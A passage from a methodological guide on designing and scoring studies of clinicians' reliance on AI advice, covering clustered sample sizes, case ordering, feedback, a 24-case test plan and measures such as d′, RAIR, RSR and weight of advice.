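The number of errors each person sees determines what researchers can learn about individuals. The two errors per person in the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues were too few to tell careful readers from lucky ones. Four to six errors give at least a rough indication, because someone who tosses a coin for every case has only a 6% chance of catching all four errors and a less than 2% chance of catching all six.

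To learn about errors in general, researchers need to include many different errors across the whole study. In the earlier invented example, researchers who tested only the tenfold overdose of enoxaparin would report that clinicians catch 95% of an aid's mistakes, and those who tested only the missing advice on naproxen would report 15%. Recruiting 600 more people would make either figure more precise, but the figure would still describe only one error.

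The trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* shows how much this can matter. Its 22 physicians in the group with flawed advice each faced the same three errors, so there were 22 × 3 = 66 opportunities to be misled. But 66 judgements from 22 people carry less information than 66 judgements from 66 people, because a careful physician tends to be careful every time. Statisticians allow for this with the formula

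effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of judgements and *m* is the number in each cluster, meaning a group of judgements that resemble one another. The Greek letter ρ (rho) measures how strong the resemblance is, from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). Assume that ρ is 0.2. If the clusters are people, each contains three judgements:

66 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.2) = 66 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 47

Judgements of the same error also resemble one another, because some errors are easier to catch than others. If the clusters are errors, each contains 22 judgements:

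66 ÷ (1 + 21 × 0.2) = 66 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 13

The 66 judgements therefore give about as much information as 13 independent ones on how often physicians accept wrong advice in general. If physicians accepted half of the wrong recommendations, the margin of error would be roughly ±27 percentage points, compared with ±12 for 66 independent judgements. NEJM Clinician reports that 70% of participants consulted the AI. If the same share did so for each error, only about 46 of the 66 judgements came from a physician who had read the wrong advice. The effective sample would still be about 12, because the number of errors limits it far more than the number of physicians who read them.

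Adding more physicians would hardly help. As their number grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of errors divided by ρ, so with three errors and a ρ of 0.2 it cannot exceed 15.

The next table applies the same formula to four experiments, assuming ρ is 0.2 in each. The true value of ρ is unknown and may differ between studies.

| Experiment | Judgements of wrong advice | Different errors | Effective sample, clustered by person | Effective sample, clustered by error |
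|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | 66 | 3 | 47 | 13 |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | 150 | 15 | 65 | 54 |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 324 | 12 | 101 | 52 |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 748 | 22 | 249 | 98 |

The breast imaging study by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues gets as much information from 150 judgements as Dratsch and colleagues got from 324. Each case had correct advice on one form and wrong advice on the other, so all 15 patients appeared with wrong advice, although each trainee saw only seven or eight errors. The analysis of what made trainees follow wrong advice accounted for clustering by trainee but not by case, so its margins of error are probably somewhat too narrow.

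Clustering by error matters less for some questions. Qazi and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether physicians given flawed advice did worse than those given sound advice. Both groups saw the same six patients, so hard patients lowered both groups' scores. But if one of the three errors was far more misleading than the others, the 14-point gap mostly reflects that error, and a trial with three other errors might find a gap of 5 or 25 points.

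Researchers sometimes count judgements as though each came from a different person and case. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* gives its sample size as 360 readings, which came from nine readers who each read 20 scans twice. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, the number of readings in which inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable fell from 19 of 30 to seven of 30. Those 30 readings came from three readers judging ten scans each, so one unusually trusting reader could account for much of the drop.

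Choudhury and colleagues avoided this mistake in their analysis of trust by using a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants and between cases. But they reported acceptance and rejection as simple counts. If ρ is 0.2, their figure of 50% for wrong advice has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, rather than the four it would have if all 748 judgements were independent.

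### The order of the cases

Researchers sometimes arrange the opening cases to shape participants' impression of the aid. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues first showed their 27 radiologists ten mammograms with correct AI ratings, to establish the system's credibility. All 12 wrong ratings were among the next 40 mammograms.

This opening is partly realistic, because a radiologist who has used a good product for months will have seen it succeed many times. But every participant began with ten successes, so the experiment can't show whether those successes made the later errors more persuasive. A second group that saw an error among the first ten mammograms would have made that comparison possible.

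In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) varied the position of an error. They asked 364 people to imagine that they were either military operators or social media moderators who protect children. For each of 14 images, participants saw an AI's label, said whether they agreed with it, and then saw the correct label. Most participants saw one false alarm, where the AI labelled something harmless as a threat, and it came first, last or at a random point. The remaining participants saw no error.

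The researchers also varied how serious the false alarm was, based on ratings from 117 other people. The table shows average trust in the AI at the end, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Error first | Error at random | Error last | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious error | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Minor error | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

Minor errors made almost no difference to trust, wherever they came. A serious error lowered trust, most of all when it came last. One participant who saw the error first described going from thinking "bad AI tool" to "surprisingly really good AI tool" as the right answers accumulated.

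The effect of timing is less certain than that of severity. The two groups that saw no error differed by 0.14 points, which gives an idea of how much averages can vary by chance. The groups that saw a serious error at the start and at the end differed by 0.26. When Freel and colleagues left out the groups with no error, the evidence that timing mattered more for serious errors weakened (p = 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05).

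They also conclude that late, serious errors did more damage in the military setting. Compared with no error, such an error lowered trust by 0.85 points in the military setting and 0.55 points in the social media setting, where the drop was not statistically significant. However, a direct test found no significant difference between the settings in how timing and severity combined to affect trust.

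The main limitation for designing a reliance test is that Freel and colleagues measured trust after the last image. An error on that image is fresh in people's minds when they fill in the questionnaire, but there are no later decisions for it to affect. A designer who asks about trust at the end should therefore not always place a serious error last. To learn whether an early error makes people more careful, researchers have to look at what those people do in later cases.

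*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) provides some evidence of this from people who supervised an AI agent that writes software. Some tasks contained a silent defect, which people could find only by looking for it, and some contained a failure that anyone could see. People resolved 12 of 24 silent defects directly after a visible failure, and one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference is large, but it comes from only 35 tasks, and one or two unusually hard defects could have produced much of it.

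A medical study found no such effect. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review, reports that researchers varied the order in which physicians saw right and wrong diagnostic suggestions, and that the order did not affect whether physicians accepted later ones. The failure in the software study was impossible to miss, but the physicians may not have noticed the wrong suggestions and so may have had no reason to become more careful.

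If obvious errors do make people more alert for a case or two, they can distort a test with a fixed order. Suppose the tenfold overdose always comes just before the case with the wrong schedule. Participants may then catch the second error unusually often, and the designer may conclude that it is easy to spot. Giving each participant a different random order prevents any one case from always following an obvious error. Researchers can also record what came immediately before each error and check whether it affected how often participants caught the error.

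A fixed opening makes sense only when the study is testing how the opening cases affect people, for instance if a hospital wants to know how staff respond to the first error after a long run of good advice. Such a study should still include a group that sees the error early.

### Whether to give feedback

Feedback lets participants learn how good the aid is. The clinicians in Choudhury and colleagues' study received it after every case but seem to have made limited use of it. They accepted about two-thirds of all recommendations, although fewer than half were right and they lost points for each wrong one they accepted. Because the cases came in a fixed order and all the clinicians received feedback, it is impossible to tell how many recommendations they would have accepted without it.

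In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants often felt very confident after missing a silent defect, and seeing the outcomes of one round did not correct their confidence in the next. People who learn that they missed a defect don't necessarily learn how to find the next one.

Feedback also makes participants' responses depend partly on the answers to earlier cases. If participants know how many errors to expect, they can even keep count and work out how many are left. A clinician who has been told that six of 24 recommendations are wrong, and has already seen six errors, can safely accept the rest.

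Anthis and colleagues separated learning from measurement. Participants learned about the tool in the first ten tasks by guessing each time whether it would succeed and then seeing the result. In the second part, they learned nothing about their own results until the study was over. A designer can copy this if participants need some experience of the tool before the test begins.

For most reliance tests, the simplest choice is to give no feedback until the end. The researchers should then go through every wrong recommendation with the participants, so that no clinician leaves believing that a patient with weak kidneys can have enoxaparin every 12 hours. Studies of how people learn from an aid's mistakes need feedback after each case, and a comparison group that receives none.

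### What to tell participants about the aid

What people hear about an aid can affect how much they rely on it, even when its performance stays the same. In one of the speed-dating experiments that Tajima used, researchers gave people different accuracy figures for a model that was right 80% of the time. People who read that it was 60% accurate agreed with it about 75% of the time, and those who read that it was 95% accurate agreed about 82% of the time.

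A designer who has raised the error rate for the test therefore has to decide which accuracy figure to give participants. Suppose the aid is right 95% of the time at work but only 75% of the time in the test. Telling participants 95% would mislead them about the cases in front of them, but if they hear 75%, they may check more carefully than they would at work.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested traffic-light signals on six cases, half of which had deliberate errors. One group saw an accuracy figure that was correct for ChatGPT in general but too high for these cases, so a physician who took it at face value would have expected too few errors.

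Freel and colleagues told participants only that the AI "may not be perfect", which is honest and doesn't commit the researchers to a number. Researchers running a clinical test could write, "The aid is usually right but sometimes makes mistakes. Please treat each patient as you would at work." They should not reveal how many errors the set contains, and should never describe the session as a test of whether people can catch the AI's mistakes, because that would put participants in the same position as the warned reviewers in a pilot.

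Everyone in the study should read the same description, and the researchers should publish its exact wording. To test how much a stated accuracy figure matters, they can instead vary the figure between groups and keep the cases the same.

### A plan for 24 cases

The following plan for the medication aid from the coverage table uses 24 invented patients. Each participant sees every patient once. The aid is right for 18 patients and wrong for six, an error rate of 25%.

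The designer uses 16 patients to test for subtle errors. The earlier ranking put four failures at the top: apixaban without a bleeding-risk assessment, heart medicines for a frail patient, a slightly wrong kidney limit, and methotrexate without folic acid. The designer writes four patients for each failure and divides the 16 into four groups, each with one patient per failure. Every patient has one version with right advice and one with wrong advice.

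Four more patients test for obvious errors, and the last four come with a note from a senior doctor. The designer then prepares four forms and rotates the versions between them:

| Patients | Form 1 | Form 2 | Form 3 | Form 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Subtle errors | Right advice | Right advice | Right advice |
| 5–8 | Right advice | Subtle errors | Right advice | Right advice |
| 9–12 | Right advice | Right advice | Subtle errors | Right advice |
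| 13–16 | Right advice | Right advice | Right advice | Subtle errors |
| 17–20 | Obvious error for 17 | Obvious error for 18 | Obvious error for 19 | Obvious error for 20 |
| 21–24, with a doctor's note | Only the doctor is right about 21; only the aid about 22 | Only the doctor is right about 22; only the aid about 23 | Only the doctor is right about 23; only the aid about 24 | Only the doctor is right about 24; only the aid about 21 |

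If a form doesn't mention a patient in the last two rows, the aid is right about that patient, and for patients 21 to 24 the doctor agrees with the aid. On every form, the aid and the doctor are each right about three of the four patients with a note, so participants gain nothing by always siding with one of them.

Each patient appears with wrong advice on exactly one form, so comparisons of right and wrong advice use responses to the same 24 patients. Some but not all clinicians should be able to treat each patient correctly without advice, because each case has to be a useful test with both kinds of advice.

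Eighty clinicians take part, with 20 randomly assigned to each form. Another 20 see the same patients without advice, which shows how often people get each case right on their own. Everyone writes the final prescription instead of choosing between "accept" and "reject", because in the folic acid cases they need to add something the aid left out. The aid shows no confidence figures.

A computer randomizes the order of cases for each participant but puts three of the six errors in each half of the session. Otherwise, some people would see most of the errors while fresh and others while tired. About a quarter of participants see an error in the first case, and another quarter see at least four correct recommendations before the first error. The researchers can compare these two groups to see whether early correct recommendations make people less careful. Participants read the short description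 of the aid given above and receive no feedback until the end.

The 80 clinicians make 320 judgements of subtle errors, four each, and 20 people judge each of the 16 errors. With a ρ of 0.2 and clustering by error, the effective sample is

320 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.2) = 320 ÷ 4.8 ≈ 67

If all 80 participants had seen the same four errors, the effective sample size would be 320 ÷ 16.8, or about 19. Rotating the versions reduces the margin of error from about 22 percentage points to 12 without lengthening the sessions. The real gain will be somewhat smaller, because four patient cases written for the same failure are more alike than cases with unrelated errors. For the same reason, the results apply only to these four failures, not to everything the aid might get wrong.

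The plan is weaker for the other types of case. Each participant sees one obvious error and two cases in which the aid and a doctor disagree, with each right once. That is enough to estimate how a group of 80 responds to these particular cases, but not to identify which clinicians defer to senior colleagues. A hospital that cares most about deference could include a doctor's note in eight cases and reduce the number of subtle errors to 12.

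If there is money to expand the study, it is better spent on writing new errors than on recruiting more participants. Doubling the number of clinicians to 160 would raise the effective sample for subtle errors only from 67 to 73. Writing another 16 patient cases and spreading them over eight forms, so that ten clinicians judge each error, would raise it to 114 with the original 80 clinicians.

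## Scoring whether people relied on the advice appropriately

In a reliance test, people may accept or reject each recommendation, answer before and after seeing it, estimate a number, or write a diagnosis or prescription in their own words. The form of the answer determines which measures researchers can use.

### Counting what people accept

With accept-or-reject answers, researchers calculate two rates:

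over-reliance rate = wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all wrong recommendations

under-reliance rate = right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations

In Choudhury and colleagues' study, the clinicians accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations and 568 of 680 right ones, so their over-reliance rate was 50% and their under-reliance rate was 16%.

Combining the two rates into one score can hide a problem. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions even though participants got no better at rejecting wrong advice. The AI's advice was right for three-quarters of the cars, so the rate for right advice counted three times as much as the rate for wrong advice.

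### Better judgement or more suspicion

Suppose a training course lowers clinicians' over-reliance rate. The clinicians may have become better at telling right advice from wrong, or they may just reject more advice, whether right or wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect a faint signal in noise, can distinguish between these explanations.

The theory assumes that the clinician finds each recommendation more or less convincing, and accepts it if it is convincing enough to pass her threshold. Right recommendations are more convincing on average, but some wrong ones are more convincing than some right ones. d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the average for right recommendations and the average for wrong ones, in standard deviations. The measure c shows where her threshold lies. It is zero if the threshold is midway between the averages, negative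 if she leans towards accepting and positive if she leans towards rejecting.

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the share of right advice that people accept and F is the share of wrong advice that they accept. The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. For Choudhury and colleagues' clinicians, H is 83.5% and F is 50%:

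d′ = 0.98 − 0 = 0.98

c = −½ × (0.98 + 0) = −0.49

The clinicians could tell right advice from wrong to some extent (d′ of about 1.1), and they leaned towards accepting advice (c of about −0.6). Both figures exclude the 50 blank decisions.

The next table shows two invented courses for these clinicians.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any course | 84% | 50% | 0.98 | −0.49 |
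| After course A | 69% | 31% | 0.99 | 0 |
| After course B | 93% | 31% | 1.97 | −0.49 |

Both courses cut the over-reliance rate from 50% to 31%. Course B taught its clinicians to recognise errors, but Course A only made its clinicians more suspicious, so they now reject almost a third of the correct advice.

A lean towards accepting isn't necessarily a fault. The best threshold depends on how often the aid is wrong and how much harm each mistake does:

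best c = ln[(share of advice that is wrong × harm of accepting it) ÷ (share that is right × harm of rejecting it)] ÷ d′

In the test, 52% of the advice was wrong. If accepting wrong advice did as much harm as rejecting right advice, the best c would have been about 0.1, so the clinicians, whose c was −0.49, accepted too much advice. With an aid that is wrong 5% of the time, the same c would be about right if accepting wrong advice did 12 times as much harm as rejecting right advice.

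People can also take too little of the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* applies signal detection to ten sets of data, including one in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 51% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 87% of the time. People could have done better by taking more of its advice, without getting any better at judging it.

The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that experienced clinicians trusted AI less than junior ones did, which may be sensible because they have less to gain from it. But clinicians often couldn't tell which recommendations were wrong. A group can therefore have a reasonable c but a poor d′.

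Calculating d′ for one person is harder. Someone who accepts none of six wrong recommendations has an F of zero, and z(0) is infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total, which turns 0 out of 6 into 0.5 out of 7, or 7%. With so few wrong recommendations, the result is only a rough guide to that person's ability.

### Measures for people who answer twice

In an answer-first design, researchers can look only at the decisions where the advice contradicted someone.

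Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked 86 people to judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. In one block of 40 pairs, participants answered alone and saw the AI's prediction only if it contradicted them. They then answered again. The AI was right about 37 of the 40 pairs. The published percentages work out to these counts:

| First answer | AI's prediction | Final answer | Decisions |
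|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 200 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 138 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 161 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 31 |
| Right | Right | Right (no second answer) | 2,844 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong (no second answer) | 66 |

The simplest measure is the switch rate:

switch rate = answers changed to the AI's ÷ first answers that differed from the AI's = (200 + 31) ÷ 530 = 44%

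A high switch rate can be good, or it can be a sign of blind obedience. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians switched to the AI's diagnosis in 395 of 499 disagreements (79%), and 379 of those switches led to the right diagnosis.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced two measures that take correctness into account. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people who were wrong on their own accept correct advice. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often people who were right on their own keep their answer when the advice is wrong.

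RAIR = 200 ÷ (200 + 138) = 59%

RSR = 161 ÷ (161 + 31) = 84%

The participants were better at resisting wrong advice than at accepting right advice. Researchers should report both rates rather than their average, which is 50% for someone who never changes an answer and also for someone who always switches to the AI's answer.

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) also uses accuracy with initial disagreement, the share of initial disagreements that end in a right answer. For the face-matching experiment, that is (200 + 161) ÷ 530, or 68%. Like any total, it depends on how often the AI is right when the person and the AI disagree.

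The results from He and colleagues also show why researchers should look beyond the average participant. In a logical reasoning task with 249 people, a tutorial that revealed people's mistakes seemed to help those who had overrated their own performance, but those who had underrated themselves relied on the AI significantly less appropriately afterward. These effects would partly cancel out in an average over everyone.

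RAIR and RSR also have weaknesses. In the face-matching block, each person had on average about four chances to accept a correction and about two to resist an error. With two chances, RSR can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Different people's scores also come from different cases. A very good face matcher gets only the hardest pairs wrong, so her RAIR depends on whether she accepts corrections on those, while a weaker participant's RAIR also includes easier ones.

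Both measures also leave out cases where people change their answer after the AI has agreed with it. In the ear-disease study, clinicians gave up 46 correct diagnoses, and the AI had agreed with 33 of them. The AI's advice gave them no reason to change those 33, so the clinicians may have had second thoughts or been guessing.

### One set of answers, five over-reliance rates

Researchers also define over-reliance differently for people who answer twice. Each row below uses the same face-matching block.

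| Decisions counted as over-reliance | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 31 switches from right to wrong | All 3,440 decisions | 0.9% |
| 31 switches from right to wrong | All 530 disagreements | 5.8% |
| 31 switches from right to wrong | All 258 wrong predictions | 12% |
| 31 switches from right to wrong | The 192 wrong predictions that participants saw | 16% |
| 97 final answers that matched a wrong prediction | All 258 wrong predictions | 38% |

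Kokje and colleagues report the 0.9%. The formula in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review would give 5.8%, although the review's main text defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice, whether or not the person was right at first.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, use a definition that would give 16%. In one of their experiments, doctors chose between four diagnoses before and after seeing a simulated AI's answer. When their trust was high, doctors switched to 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses that contradicted their first choice, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. The 26% isn't comparable with the 50% for Choudhury and colleagues' clinicians, because the 50% includes people who might have made the same error alone.

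With four options, a doctor can also move from one wrong diagnosis to another. Srinivasan and Thomason count this as over-reliance if the new diagnosis is the AI's. RSR leaves this switch out because the doctor's first diagnosis was already wrong.

The definition of over-reliance can change which design looks safer. In another block of the face-matching experiment, the same people saw the AI's prediction beside the photographs and answered once. They went along with 73 of the 258 wrong predictions, or 2.1% of all decisions. Over-reliance was significantly lower, at 0.9%, when people first answered before seeing the prediction. But Kokje and colleagues point out that the 0.9% rises to 2.8% if it includes the 66 errors that people had already made in their first answers and that the AI made too.

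Neither comparison isolates the effect of the advice, because the 73 people would have made some of the same errors without seeing the prediction. Their first answers, given before they saw any prediction, provide a rough baseline: they made the AI's mistake in 26% of the cases where it was wrong. They made it in 28% in the one-answer block, where the prediction was on screen from the start, and in 38% in the answer-first block, once they had seen the prediction and given a final answer. On these figures, wrong advice added about three points in the one-answer block and 12 in the answer-first block, although the published over-reliance rate is lower for answering first.

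That estimate is uncertain because the wrong predictions involved only nine pairs of faces. People who expect a second chance may also take less care over their first answer, so people who never see advice would be a fairer baseline.

The choice of cases also affects the signal detection measures. Across all final answers in the answer-first block, people agreed with 96% of the AI's right predictions and 38% of its wrong ones, which gives a c of −0.70. Where their first answer had differed from the AI's, they switched to 59% of right predictions and 16% of wrong ones, which gives a c of 0.38. The same people therefore seem to lean towards the AI if the count includes the many cases in which they agreed with it from the start, and against it otherwise.

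*Beyond AI advice* counts only cases where the advice contradicted a person's first answer. Averaged over its ten datasets, people adopted the advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, which is a lean towards rejecting the advice. This doesn't conflict with the lean towards accepting among Choudhury and colleagues' clinicians, because they never gave a first answer and so their disagreements with the advice can't be counted separately.

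### When people choose whether to see the advice

Scoring is also harder when an aid shows advice only on request. In another of Kokje and colleagues' experiments, 80 people could press a key to see the AI's prediction and did so for about a quarter of the pairs. They agreed with the AI more when they had asked for its prediction than when it appeared automatically. But people probably ask when they are unsure, so the difference doesn't show that asking makes them more trusting. To measure the effect of offering a choice, researchers should compare all the cases where people could choose with all the cases where they couldn't.

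The requests themselves can be informative. In a third experiment, everyone saw the prediction and could ask for a score showing how similar the AI rated the faces. People asked for it on 19.9% of the wrong predictions and 12.0% of the right ones. Some may have sensed that something was wrong, but the pairs the AI got wrong may also have been harder for people.

### Estimates and the weight of advice

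When people estimate a number before and after the advice, researchers can measure how far they move:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it completely. Take the earlier example of a pathologist who first estimates 45% tumour cells, sees the AI's estimate of 20% and settles on 24%. Her weight of advice is 21 ÷ 25 = 0.84. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review has the fraction upside down, which would give 1.19.)

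The vertical bars remove minus signs, which hides the direction of the change. If she starts at 22%, sees advice of 20% and moves to 25%, the formula gives 1.5, as if she had moved toward the advice and past it. Without the bars it gives −1.5, which shows that she moved away. When the first estimate is very close to the advice, a tiny change produces a very large weight, and when they are equal the weight is undefined. Researchers should set a minimum gap between the first estimate and the advice before the study, and report how many estimates fall below it.

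The weight measures how much the advice influenced someone, but not whether it helped. In the earlier example, the true figure was 26%, so the pathologist's move from 45% to 24% made her estimate more accurate. If the true figure were 44%, the same move would have raised her error from one point to 20. Researchers need separate weights for good and bad advice, along with the person's error before and after the advice. Even for good advice, a weight of 1 isn't always ideal. If a person and an AI are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the best estimate is the average of the two, a weight of 0.5.

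### Agreement without influence

Free-text answers are closest to real clinical work, but someone has to decide which ones match the correct diagnosis. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients and wrote down up to three diagnoses after each one. Three other family doctors judged the answers without knowing whether the doctor had seen AI advice. They accepted synonyms, and accepted a broader diagnosis only if a family doctor couldn't have narrowed it down. The judges' agreement was 0.90, where 1 is perfect.

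The AI "copilot" listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses. The doctors saw its suggestions in 140 randomly chosen consultations but not in the other 120, so researchers could check how often doctors agreed with advice they had never seen.

| | Doctors saw the suggestions | Doctors didn't see them |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion | 29 of 51 (56.9%) | 19 of 47 (40.4%) |
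| First diagnosis matched a right suggestion | 73 of 89 (82.0%) | 47 of 73 (64.4%) |

Doctors who couldn't see the copilot's suggestions made the same errors as the copilot in 40.4% of consultations, so accepting its suggestions can't explain all of the 56.9%. Many of the cases were hard enough to mislead both the doctors and the copilot. The copilot also had only the conversation to work from, so if a doctor never asked about an important symptom, neither had that information.

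After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, seeing a wrong suggestion raised the rate of errors that matched it by 17 percentage points. The difference was not statistically significant (95% interval −2.7 to 36.8), and the true effect could be anywhere from zero to very large.

The method that *Beyond AI advice* uses for studies with a separate control group turns such a comparison into an estimate of influence:

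influence = (match rate with advice − match rate without) ÷ (1 − match rate without)

For wrong suggestions, this gives (56.9 − 40.4) ÷ (100 − 40.4), or about 28%. The copilot led doctors to make its error in roughly 28% of the consultations where they would have avoided it without the suggestion. The figure for right suggestions is about 49%. Both estimates are rough because the interval above is wide.

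*Beyond AI advice* applies the formula to each case and averages the results, counting a case as zero if people moved away from the advice. This can exaggerate the advice's influence. If the advice had no effect, the match rate would still rise in some cases and fall in others by chance, and replacing the falls with zeros would make the average positive. It is better to keep the negative values.

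Cusacovich and colleagues also scored benefit and harm by different rules. They counted a doctor as accurate if any of the three diagnoses was right, but they checked only the first diagnosis for matches with wrong suggestions. A copilot suggestion that a doctor added as a second possibility therefore counted toward accuracy if it was right but didn't count as adopted if it was wrong. Seeing the suggestions raised accuracy from 62.3% to 74.6% when any of the three diagnoses could count. On the first diagnosis alone, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 57.0%, an increase that could be due to chance. Researchers should use the same rule to score benefit and harm.

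A wrong suggestion can also do harm when the person's final answer doesn't match it. In the ear-disease study, clinicians who rejected the AI's diagnosis sometimes chose a third one, and only 33 of the 104 rejections ended in a right answer. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* argues that researchers often confuse how people rely on advice with how good their decisions are. A clinician who rejects the double dose of enoxaparin and prescribes half the correct dose has avoided over-reliance, but her patient is still at risk.

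### Asking people whether the advice is right

Researchers can also ask participants whether they think the advice is right. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, did this with ten physicians in Japan. Each physician read 20 medical histories based on real patients, each with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses. Half of the lists included the right diagnosis. The physicians had three minutes per case to say whether they thought the list included it and to name up to three diagnoses of their own.

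They judged the list correctly in 123 of 200 cases, or 61.5%. That is better than the 50% they would have scored by always saying yes, but the total hides a strong lean:

| | Physician said the diagnosis was on the list | Physician said it wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| It was on the list | 87 | 13 |
| It wasn't | 64 | 36 |

These counts give a d′ of 0.77 and a c of −0.74. The physicians believed nearly two-thirds of the lists that lacked the right diagnosis. Asked afterwards how accurate the lists were in general, they guessed 72.5% on average. That is close to the 75.5% of lists they had accepted, but well above the true accuracy of 50%.

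Physicians found the right diagnosis in 54.5% of the cases where they had judged the list correctly and 20.8% of the others. Sakamoto and colleagues treat judging the list correctly as contributing to diagnostic accuracy. But recognising the diagnosis may instead lead physicians to judge the list correctly, since a physician who recognises appendicitis only has to look for it on the list. Asking physicians to judge the list didn't clearly improve their accuracy. The ten who were asked found 41.5% of the diagnoses, and ten others who saw the same cases and lists without being asked found 46%, a difference that could be due to chance.

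The question measures whether people can tell right advice from wrong. Appropriate reliance also requires them to act on that judgment, and their final decisions show whether they do. Because the question may prompt people to check the advice, researchers should ask it after the final decision, or ask only some of the participants.

### Choosing a measure for each type of case

Experimenters haven't settled on a common set of measures. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 16 report the accuracy of final decisions, 13 report over-reliance and only 8 report under-reliance. RAIR appears in 10, RSR in 9 and the switch rate in 8. Only one uses the weight of advice, probably because people choose between options in most of the tasks.

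Raees and Papangelis call for standard measures. Standard definitions would certainly make studies easier to compare, but no single measure works for every type of case:

| Case | What participants do | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice on a hard case | Answer before and after the advice | RAIR |
| Obvious error | Accept or reject the advice | Over-reliance rate, separate from the rate for subtle errors |
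| Subtle error | Answer before and after the advice | RSR |
| Subtle error, with a group that gets no advice | Answer once | Influence |
| Omission | Write the full prescription | Share who add what is missing, minus the share who add it for patients who don't need it |
| The aid contradicts a senior doctor | Choose a treatment | d′ and c for siding with the aid |
| No settled answer | Choose a treatment | Share who side with the aid, with no score for right or wrong |
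| Estimate of a number | Estimate before and after the advice | Weight of advice, separately for good and bad advice |

RSR is especially useful when the advice is wrong on a hard case, as in Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles. It excludes people who would have been wrong even without the advice, so their errors aren't counted as excessive trust.

In the earlier plan for 24 cases, 80 clinicians answer once with advice and 20 others answer without it, so scoring the subtle errors requires the influence formula. If 50% of the clinicians with advice prescribe a certain wrong dose and 30% of those without it do the same, the influence is (50 − 30) ÷ (100 − 30), or 29%.

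When the aid and a senior doctor disagree, H is the share of participants who side with the aid when it is right, and F is the share who side with it when the doctor is right. In the earlier invented example with swapped labels, those shares were 60% and 20%. They give a d′ of 1.1, which means the participants could partly tell who was right, and a c of 0.3, which means they leaned towards the doctor. The overall accuracy of 70% would not reveal that lean.

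Researchers should publish the number of decisions for every combination of first answer, advice and final answer, whichever measures they choose. Readers can then calculate any of the rates above, as they can from the face-matching results.

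## Checking whether results hold in real work

A hospital whose clinicians catch most of the wrong advice in a 24-case test still has to judge whether they would do the same on a busy ward. The ward differs from the test in several ways, some of which make clinicians more likely to catch wrong advice and some less likely.

| In the test | On the ward | Likely effect on the share of errors caught at work |
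|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the advice is wrong | Perhaps 5% or less is wrong | Lower, because people tend to miss rare errors |
| No patient can come to harm | A patient may bleed | Higher, because clinicians have more reason to check |
| The clinician has one task | Other patients are waiting and colleagues interrupt | Lower |
| She sees only the case | She can phone a pharmacist, question the patient or repeat a blood test | Higher |
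| She may have to accept or reject the advice | She can follow part of it, or start a drug and review it tomorrow | Unclear, because the test may not count partial corrections |

Subtracting a fixed amount from the test score cannot correct for all this. Evidence from settings closer to real work would help, but there is little of it. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 45 studies, of which 26 were surveys, 17 took place in simulated laboratory settings and two in real clinical settings. In 12 of the 45, researchers controlled the advice of a simulated AI, and only three used large language models. Only one study followed clinicians over time, and it found that they followed clinical guidelines increasingly closely during two weeks with an aid.

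According to the review, simulations are a reasonable, and maybe even preferable, way to find out how one factor affects decisions, but it is doubtful that their results apply directly to practice. The review excluded studies with fewer than 30 clinicians, so it may understate how many small studies have been done in hospitals.

One study in the review found that a time limit made clinicians' diagnoses worse when they worked alone but not when they had an AI, because they relied on it. This helps when the AI's advice is right, but clinicians who rely on it to save time will presumably also do so when it is wrong.

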